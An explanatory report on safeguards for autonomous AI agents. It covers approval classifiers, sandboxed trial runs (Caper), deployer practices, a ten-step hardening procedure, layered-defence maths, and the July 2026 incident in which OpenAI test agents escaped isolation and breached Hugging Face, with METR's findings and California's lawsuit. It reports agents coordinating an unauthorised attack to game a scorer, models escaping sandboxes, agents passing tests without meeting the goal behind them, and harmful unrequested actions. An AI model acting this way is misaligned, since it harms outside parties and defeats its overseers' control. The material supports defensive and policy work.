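OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a reviewer should see. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. This reviewer could therefore check whether job "abc123" appeared in an earlier search, which Claude Code's classifier can't do. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, which Anthropic was trying to avoid. The Trajectory Labs results don't show which choice is better, because the underlying models differed so much.

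Codex's arrangement leaves actions inside the sandbox unreviewed. The agent could delete a week of uncommitted work in the project folder without any review, whereas Claude Code's classifier would at least review a shell command that did this. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm within the sandbox, or make its request to leave look harmless.

### Running the command before approving it

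Both systems judge a command before it runs, so they can miss harm that isn't visible in its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may clear a build folder in one project and erase the source code and its history in another.

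The Caper system runs each command before deciding whether to keep its changes. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and records what happens. A short report lists the files that changed, any secrets the command read and any connections it attempted. A separate model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The sandbox adds about half a second to each approved command.

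In one test, a user asked for a database migration, a routine change to a database's structure, but the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly the one the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver refused the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part.

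Wu and colleagues compared the systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a careless approach to a legitimate request causes harm. YoloFS-Ext, which Wu's team built, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool does hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same command.

| System | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
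|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which share a harness, an agent and an approving model. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the approver was GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither is an Anthropic model, so the figures compare two designs and don't measure the product Claude Code users have. YoloFS-Ext also consists entirely of the kind of harm that Caper was built to expose, so the smaller gap on SABER is the better guide to ordinary work.

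Observing a command's effects helps because it lets the approving model tell most dangerous commands from their harmless twins. In a further experiment, the model only predicted the effects from the command and the files it used. Harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it couldn't reliably determine which commands were safe.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. A request that deletes a cloud database takes effect on someone else's servers, so Wu and colleagues keep the network off during the trial run. If PocketOS had used Caper, the report would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, which is routine for a coding agent whose company hosts software there. The approver would have had to read the command to learn that the request would delete a volume.

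## How a deployer can build its own safeguards: Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health

PocketOS could have saved its database by keeping one token where the agent couldn't read it, regardless of whether a person or software was approving commands. Decisions like that belong to the deployer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three companies make them. Anthropic published the article in August to promote auto mode, and the four people Vorwerck quotes all like the product and mention no damage. The article is good evidence of how companies use agents but weak evidence of how safe that use is.

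### What the companies leave running

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs agents overnight to improve its driving software's evaluation scores. An agent studies cases the software missed, proposes a change, runs experiments and tries again. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, started one run at 10 pm that lasted until 5 am and produced three pull requests.

Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype reviewer. A hook, a small program that the harness runs before each action, sent the action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% of actions and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out. His design kept a person in charge of sensitive decisions, but a task with 250 tool calls would have sent that person about 25 questions, and nobody would have answered those that arrived at 3 am.

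Nuro's engineers also use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Zhou goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews a pull request on his behalf.

Vorwerck writes that the agent can tell from the score whether it is improving. But agents in the GitHub complaints sometimes passed a test without achieving the goal behind it, so a team that works this way should also check the results on cases the agent has never seen.

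Gusto, which sells payroll and other software to small businesses, uses unattended agents for more modest jobs, such as compiling daily notes from GitHub, Slack and the work tracker Jira. Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through a proxy, a server between the agents and the tools. The proxy inspects prompts and guards the tools, so an agent already has narrow permissions before auto mode reviews anything.

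The proxy handles requests that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A web request sent from a shell would bypass the proxy unless the network forced all traffic through it. A request of that kind deleted PocketOS's data. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, guards against this by leaving auto mode and checking each action himself when a session touches production infrastructure or sends requests straight to live services.

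Martin Emde's team at Gusto found a blocked action in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective. It may be, but the figure doesn't separate dangerous actions from false alarms.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February and connected the tool to its sales, customer support and data systems. Its engineers share a standard workflow in which the agent picks up a task, gathers background, tests its assumptions and writes the code. The agent stops only when it needs information it can't find. Garner also collects telemetry, an automatic record of how people use the tool. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering, says it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry.

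These are shared practices more than company-wide restrictions. Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, but Vorwerck presents this as Magnussen's own adjustment. Teams that handle Garner's core intellectual property tune the classifier's instructions for themselves, making them stricter or looser.

Vorwerck doesn't mention any of the three companies using backups, expiring credentials or a rehearsed way to stop a run. A deployer who copied their practices would still have to decide how to handle these.

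### Steps 1 and 2: list the agent's actions and sort them

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs overnight and deploy the fixes to staging, where testers try them in the morning. The company can prepare in ten steps.

The company first works out what the agent could do, which is usually much more than the task requires. Nobody can list every shell command, so it's easier to list the credentials, files and network addresses the agent can reach and ask what someone could do with each. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted text through the system to see where it could end up. This step is meant to find access that nobody knew about, such as the shared storage that connected Cline's triage agent to its publishing tokens. It takes engineers perhaps a day or two, and they have to repeat it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

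A deployer can easily overlook that code the agent writes, once deployed, runs on the staging server with that server's credentials. If the staging server can reach the customer database, the agent can reach it too through that code, even if its own sandbox is tightly restricted.

The second step is to sort the agent's actions. Ma (2025), in *Safe ways to let your coding agent work autonomously*, sorts them by whether they change anything. The agent can search and read freely, but it always needs approval to commit, push or delete. Ma had once asked an AI browser "how to archive repo", wanting only information, and it archived the repository. The rule is simple to apply, but it would stop an overnight agent at its first commit, even though a commit is easy to undo. Ma also lets the agent run tests freely on the grounds that they only read, but a test can run whatever code the agent has just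 written.

A more useful question is whether the company could undo an action and whom the action affects. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. Commands that affect only the agent's own user rarely cause this kind of trouble, which may be why Zhou and Magnussen both make exceptions for actions that involve other people.

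Dayos, an automation company featured in IMDA's framework, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

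Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. That seems too generous, because a company can withdraw access but can't make somebody forget what they've read. Sorting actions by reversibility helps teams avoid the mistake of guarding every action equally. Its main drawback is the time teams spend arguing over cases like this one.

### Steps 3 to 5: identity, sandbox and protected branches

In the third step, the deployer gives the agent its own identity. An agent that runs under a developer's login can reach everything the developer can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. IMDA wants each agent's identity tied to a person, department or supervising agent, and wants the agent to have no more authority than the person who delegates the work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that credentials should cover only the operations the agent needs and expire when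 the job is done.

Credentials that expire are less dangerous if they are stolen or forgotten. If Cline's publishing token had expired after each nightly release, it would probably have been useless to the thief by 17 February. But a run like Zhou's lasts longer than a one-hour token, so a service outside the sandbox has to keep issuing new ones, and attackers may target that service. IMDA also concedes that current systems don't deal well with permissions that change during a task or with agents that start other agents.

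A credential can be very narrow. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's collection of cases, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits. The agent receives reference numbers instead of salaries and bank details, so planted text can't make it reveal that data.

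The fourth step is a sandbox that limits the agent to its own copy of the code and a short list of network addresses. This guards against leaks and searches for stray tokens, because the agent can't reach secrets kept outside the sandbox. The list needs upkeep, since a build may fail when a package moves to an address that isn't on it. But a sandbox can also save work. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, let its developers use sandboxes so that agents could run some commands without constantly asking for permission.

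Sandboxes can also fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several incidents in which models under test escaped environments meant to contain them. In some, the models got out through an unintended internet connection or configuration error. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw.

Fifth, the deployer can protect shared branches and deployments, because an agent in a sandbox that allows pushes can still push bad code. The repository server can reject changes to the main branch that no colleague has approved and block the deletion of shared branches. A release job, not the agent, holds the credential for staging and deploys only code that passes the tests. The job should run the main branch's tests, since the agent could otherwise weaken a test that would have caught its faulty fix.

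These measures address unreviewed releases and lost branches, but they add work for reviewers. A reviewer can reasonably check three pull requests in a morning, but would probably approve thirty with little scrutiny, as users do with permission prompts.

### Steps 6 and 7: what to forbid and what to ask about

The sixth step is to forbid actions that are never part of the agent's job, such as deleting a database or changing who can use it, preferably in the service that would carry them out. A deny rule in the harness usually matches the text of a command, so it can stop an obvious command to delete a folder but miss a short Python script that deletes the same folder. A database that blocks deletions from the agent's account does so however the command is written.

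Approving commands by their text has a similar weakness. IMDA gives an example from Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, in which a developer approves a command that fetches a documentation page. A later command starts the same way but then writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask for new approval, but only if it flags the later command as suspicious.

Forbidding certain actions guards against destructive operations like those in the GitHub complaints. Occasionally a forbidden action will be the right one, and an employee will have to do it by hand.

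The seventh step reserves human approval for actions that are sometimes right but harmful when wrong. IMDA's examples include payments, permanent deletions, messages to people and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. It addresses the agent's wrong guesses about what the company wants. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so it should save the request until morning and start on the next bug. IMDA advises refusing by default when the people who approve actions can't be reached.

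IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how fast they respond. A low rejection rate could equally mean that nobody is reading the requests or that the requests are sensible. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic's research vendor did with its testers, and counting how many people approve it.

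### Steps 8 to 10: caps, records and rehearsals

Caps on spending and run time limit the damage from failures that build up slowly, such as the $2,400 cloud bill that nobody noticed for six months. They also help when an agent keeps trying to repair its own mistakes. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, told TechTarget that one wrong decision can lead an agent to further actions that make things worse. Budget alerts can arrive hours after the money is spent, so a fixed quota on the number and size of servers is safer. However, a cap will sometimes stop useful work halfway.

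A cap on actions lets somebody look at the results after each batch, before one mistake leads to more, but it doesn't make any single action safer. At the illustrative risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, an agent limited to 1,000 actions a night has about a 10% chance of doing at least one harmful thing that night. Over five nights, the chance is the same as for 5,000 actions in one run.

The ninth step is to put logs and backups where the agent can't alter them. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. Backups belong in a separate account whose credentials the agent never has.

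Logs and backups help the company find out what happened after a mistake and recover from it, but they don't prevent the first mistake. They require storage and time to read. The logs also need protection because they may contain secrets that the agent handled.

The tenth step is to test whether the safeguards work in practice. IMDA advises deployers to attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, ran a similar test for the property company City Developments Limited. It logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked the company's agent, over several messages, for information those accounts weren't supposed to get.

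Stopping an agent may take more than ending its session. Ma lists the keys that interrupt common coding agents, but they only help if someone is watching. An agent running overnight may have started a deployment, a rented server or another agent, any of which could continue without it. Stopping it fully therefore means cancelling its credentials, ending its processes and checking what is still running.

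A deployer also needs to rehearse the restore, and preferably time it. A rehearsal might have shown Crane how old his newest usable backup was before he needed it. Rehearsing takes a few hours of staff time and causes some disruption to staging.

### The rules for one night

The table applies the ten steps to the overnight agent. The numbers are examples that a company would set for itself.

| Action | Can the company undo it, and whom does it affect? | Rule | What enforces the rule |
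|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and bug reports | Nothing to undo, but planted text could redirect the agent | Allow reports from staff; hold outsiders' reports for a person | Filter on who wrote the report |
| Edit files and run tests | Yes; nobody else | Allow | Sandbox with a separate copy of the code |
| Install a package | Usually; a hostile package could misuse the agent's access | Allow from an approved list | Network rule |
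| Push to the agent's own branch | Yes; nobody else | Allow | Narrow token and branch rules |
| Merge into the main branch | Usually; all the developers | A person decides in the morning | Branch protection on the server |
| Deploy to staging | Yes; the testers | Allow five times a night if the main branch's tests pass | Release job |
| Change the staging database's structure | Only from a copy; the testers | Allow after an automatic snapshot | Release job |
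| Rent a server | Yes, but not the money; the company | Allow two small ones until 7 am | Cloud quota and automatic shutdown |
| Message a person | No; the recipient | Save a draft for approval | No credential for sending |
| Deploy to production or open customer data | Often not; the customers | Forbid | No credential and no network route |
| Change its own permissions, logs or backups | Often not; everyone who relies on them | Forbid | Separate administrator account |

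The sandbox would contain no production token like the one the PocketOS agent found, and the network would block requests to production even if the agent had one. Code that the agent deploys to the staging server could still bypass both protections, because it runs outside the sandbox. That server needs its own narrow credentials and network rules, and its database must be separate from the live one. Approved packages are also a risk, since people who installed Cline's tampered release thought they were getting a trusted update.

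### Why written instructions aren't an access limit

The rules in the table are access limits, so they would hold even if nobody told the agent about them. Another program checks each request against a list of permissions, whatever reasons the agent gives. A written instruction works only if the model follows it, and a long session, a persistent error or text planted by an outsider can lead the model to stop following it.

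When IMDA revised its framework in May, it added advice to prefer such system-level limits over prompts, especially for higher-risk actions. One reason it gives is that each user tends to write instructions differently, while a company can define an access limit once for everyone.

An instruction file is even weaker if the agent can edit it. Ma has agents record corrections in a file called AGENTS.md so that later sessions follow the same preferences. This is a sensible way to pass on a coding style, but a company shouldn't rely on the file to keep an agent out of production systems.

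Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's collection, used both kinds of protection for its first public-facing agent. It configured the agent with rules against disclosing trade secrets. It also gave the agent a separate memory and had employees vet outsiders' messages. If the agent breaks its rules, the separate memory still protects any trade secret that was never stored there. But the company's internal agents choose what goes into that memory, so they might still put one there.

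Instructions are still worth writing, because a rule like "fix the bug but leave the design alone" is hard to express as permissions. Telling the agent about its limits also keeps it from working all night on attempts that will fail.

### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader argument for outside controls in an essay on X, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He writes that engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. He argues that a model supplier's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for the results.

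Nadella therefore wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, as they already treat powerful employees. He doesn't assume that models are malicious, only that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies have long managed this risk with separate identities, limited privileges, logs and containment. He wants the controls on a model to sit outside it, and cites a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

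*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Nadella's seven principles. Among other things, he says that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task and that no model should check its own work. Most of this matches the ten steps, but Nadella goes further on disclosure. He wants companies to tell those affected by a failure and to share with the industry which controls failed.

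The comparison with employees is imperfect. Companies also control employees through pay, reputation and the threat of dismissal or prosecution. None of these works on a model in the same way, so companies have to rely more on technical limits. A company may also run a hundred copies of one model, all with the same weakness, whereas employees differ from one another.

Nadella has commercial reasons to make this case. Microsoft sells identity management for agents, and its cloud business offers many models, so it benefits from advice not to depend on a single one. Stressing the deployer's responsibility is also convenient for a supplier, as it was for Anthropic. But the advice on containment doesn't depend on his motives, and the six cyber agencies had published much of it in May.

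### When layers of protection fail together

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping safeguards, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. Suppose three checks miss shares m₁, m₂ and m₃ of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

m₁ × m₂ × m₃

By Anthropic's figure at launch, a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions. If a network rule misses 10% and a human reviewer misses 20%, multiplying the three rates gives 0.34%, so about one dangerous action in 300 would get past all three.

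If the checks don't fail independently, the correct formula is

m₁ × m₂|₁ × m₃|₁,₂

Here m₂|₁ is the second check's miss rate for actions that the first missed, and m₃|₁,₂ is the third check's miss rate for actions that both others missed. Suppose the network rule misses half of what gets past the classifier, and the reviewer then accepts 80% of what remains. The combined miss rate is then 6.8%, twenty times as high, although each check's overall miss rate may be the same as before. At worst the combined rate would be 10%, if everything that the best check missed also got past the other two.

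In Anthropic's tester study, the classifier and the testers tended slightly to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers approved 910. If the two had failed independently, about 100 commands (116 × 910 / 1,053) would have got past both, but 110 did.

Checks fail together when they depend on the same thing. If a classifier and a person see only the command "make clean", both will miss a deletion hidden in a project file. A reviewer who knows a classifier has already approved an action will probably read it less carefully. One overly powerful credential can also defeat several protections at once, as happened at PocketOS.

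Using one model to check another raises the same problem. Nadella recommends that models test each other but warns that a company can end up with "nested black boxes", one opaque model checking another. Choosing a different supplier's model helps only partly. Dziemian and colleagues found that prompt injections that succeed against one model often work on others.

Combining checks that work in different ways is therefore better than adding more of the same kind. If a classifier misreads a command, an expired token or a database that blocks deletions can still stop it. A delay before deletion and a backup in another account work even when every earlier check has failed, as long as somebody notices the problem in time. Gusto's combination of a proxy, a classifier and manual checks is better than three classifiers, although the proxy's prompt inspection could miss some of the same problems as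 the classifier.

### How the procedure compares with official guidance

IMDA published the first version of Singapore's framework in January 2026. It already recommended limits on agents' tools and access, traceable identities and human approval of irreversible actions. The May version added company cases and more detailed advice on choosing controls. The six cyber agencies' guidance, also from May, covers similar topics in more technical detail. Both documents broadly support all ten steps, though they cover identity and monitoring more fully than spending.

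They also recommend starting small, which is not in the ten steps. GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without MCP connections to outside tools. It used that period to build central logging and test its controls, and is now extending access to other agencies. A company with an overnight agent could likewise let it open pull requests for a few weeks before allowing it to deploy anything, though this would slow the rollout.

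IMDA focuses more on who is responsible for what. It suggests that senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams set the basic protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. One person may do all of this at a small company, but it still helps to name who can stop the agent at night.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for some measures that few small companies could manage, such as requiring an agent to prove its identity cryptographically before every privileged request and to prove that it is running unmodified code. A deployer without specialist staff would probably get more protection from a short-lived token and a separate backup account.

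The two documents differ most on which tasks to give an agent. IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks and benefits, reduce the risks and decide whether they can accept what remains. The cyber agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

Fixing bugs in staging could satisfy the agencies if the limits hold. Gusto's daily notes might too, depending on what people write in the messages. It's harder to call research on self-driving software low-risk, even if engineers review every change. The same is true of the agents at Garner, a healthcare company that has connected them to its core systems. A business that followed the agencies' advice literally would have to give up some of the uses that Anthropic's article recommends.

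## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: when the developer runs the agent

Companies like Gusto restrict agents that somebody else built, so a failure can be partly the supplier's fault. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had almost nobody else to blame, because it had trained the models, built the harness, chosen the tasks and set the limits. Hugging Face had no contract covering the test and didn't know it was happening.

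### A test that reached real systems

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software so that it can decide what safeguards they need before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such test, ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran it without the protections that customers' agents have, to see the full extent of what the models could do. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

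That isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, did the rest.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says an alert about its own systems on 19 July led it to discover the next day that its agents were probably responsible. California says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Both accounts may be partly right, since the two companies compared evidence on 20 July. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

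### METR's findings on scale and motive

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, concludes that roughly 1,200 agents communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

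Hundreds of agents attacked the company, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They could work out the hidden data by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it, and the attack was meant to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check.

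OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but it also found that impossible tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Blocked agents in the GitHub complaints behaved similarly on a smaller scale.

METR quotes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, and OpenAI found others that refused to take part, so "honest mistake" doesn't describe this behaviour well.

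METR's figures are estimates. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR writes that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

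METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but its scope is too narrow to establish what OpenAI should have foreseen.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the internal model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

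OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new research rules. Any training run or evaluation that gives tools to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol now needs automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It has also tightened the isolation of its test environments and begun rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely, which addresses the problem of impossible tasks more directly.

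OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs based on its dangerous abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the framework belonged to a team OpenAI had dissolved in July.

Some of OpenAI's findings are useful to its engineers but may weaken its legal position. In later tests, the instructions and harness that ChatGPT's customers use cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The second finding probably overstates how well the monitoring available in July would have worked, because OpenAI had since improved it using what it learned from the attack. Even so, both findings suggest that OpenAI already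 had useful precautions and hadn't applied them to this test.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The table compares the main allegations with OpenAI's public statements.

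| California alleges that | OpenAI's public position | What a court would have to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | The agents used previously unknown flaws, though some early signs should have led to a quicker response | How specific a warning has to be |
| OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during testing | It disabled some so that the test would show the models' true abilities | Whether the test also had to run without monitoring |
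| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | It has notified affected organisations and set up a process for disclosing more cases | What counts as losing control, and how many cases came before July |
| OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its experiments | It has been open about what happened | What exactly it promised, and about which models |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively | What the subpoenas required |

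The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials act against conditions that endanger or obstruct a community, such as a polluted river.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also wants the company to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists disgorgement, which means giving up gains from the wrongdoing.

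The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements can add up much faster. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had counted violations by the number of communications. The court order probably matters more to OpenAI than the fines, because it could restrict how the company tests its models.

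### What the state has to show

California's claims concern OpenAI's own decisions, so the state doesn't need to prove that an agent intended anything. A California law, AB 316, also limits how far OpenAI can defend itself by blaming the agents' autonomy.

To win its deception claim, California must show that OpenAI made statements likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to find a customer who relied on them. The state alleges that OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring of models' reasoning didn't cover the July evaluations. If the promise was that specific, the gap in monitoring is a serious problem for the company. OpenAI could answer that its statements were too general to count as promises, or that they described only the products it sells.

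The evidence on foreseeability comes largely from OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call linked it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July alert didn't know how significant some of this activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) argues from the same report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

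California seems to have the better argument. OpenAI can reply that this was, as far as it knows, the first time a group of agents had carried out an unauthorised attack, which is a fair point about the scale and coordination. But courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. An attack on an outside system isn't a remote possibility when an agent has been told to hack something and has already got onto the internet without permission.

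The complaint about missing safeguards covers both a filter that makes the model refuse to hack and a monitor that only alerts a human. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filter, because it would spoil a test of how well the model can hack. That reason doesn't justify running without the monitor, which wouldn't change what the model can do. This distinction could decide how a judge views the whole test.

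The figure of more than 80 incidents is hard to interpret. California alleges that OpenAI gave the attorney general's office this number, but says the state never received details of them all. The incidents could range from a harmless web request to something as serious as the Hugging Face incident. According to Stanciuc, the complaint says that agents reached the code repository RubyGems, Wikimedia and Australian government websites, and that some obtained employee records with names and birth dates. Incidents before July would help show that OpenAI had been warned. Later ones would not, but they would support the claim that the danger continues.

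Nuisance looks like the harder claim to prove. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, but the July attack directly harmed one company and some of its users. California argues that any system connected to the internet could be next. It also has a precedent for applying nuisance law to an industry's products. In 2017, an appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous. OpenAI can respond that it has shut down the model and changed its procedures, so there is little left for a court to stop. The strength of that response depends on whether the changes work.

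### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He is right that the problem is widespread. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

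This is a weak legal defence. The state can generally sue one company before the others, and following common practice doesn't excuse a company if the practice is careless. The classic American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible because a radio was cheap and would have prevented the loss. That was a negligence case, so it doesn't govern California's claims, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable would probably reason similarly.

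The argument may even work against OpenAI, because if every major laboratory already knew that models behave this way in tests, it is harder to claim that nobody could have expected it. The laboratories also have only their models' misbehaviour in common, and Pusateri's statement doesn't show that they all ignore an alert and carry on, or run their most dangerous tests unmonitored.

It could still help with the remedy. An order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to run similar tests, and might slow the company that has published the most about its failure. Four advocacy groups instead treat the shared problem as a reason to sue several companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written with Public Citizen and two others, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants.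 But private groups have a harder task than the attorney general, because under this law they must show that they themselves lost money or property.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that the companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. The questions to Anthropic concern the break-ins by Claude models that the company disclosed in July and traced to misconfigured evaluations.

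*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December, though the decision might slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than California could collect by counting 80 incidents.

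The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, may not cover the July test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. That fits the internal model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never planned to sell. The exemption also has a practical justification, because a company that risks a fine whenever it tests for dangerous abilities may test less.

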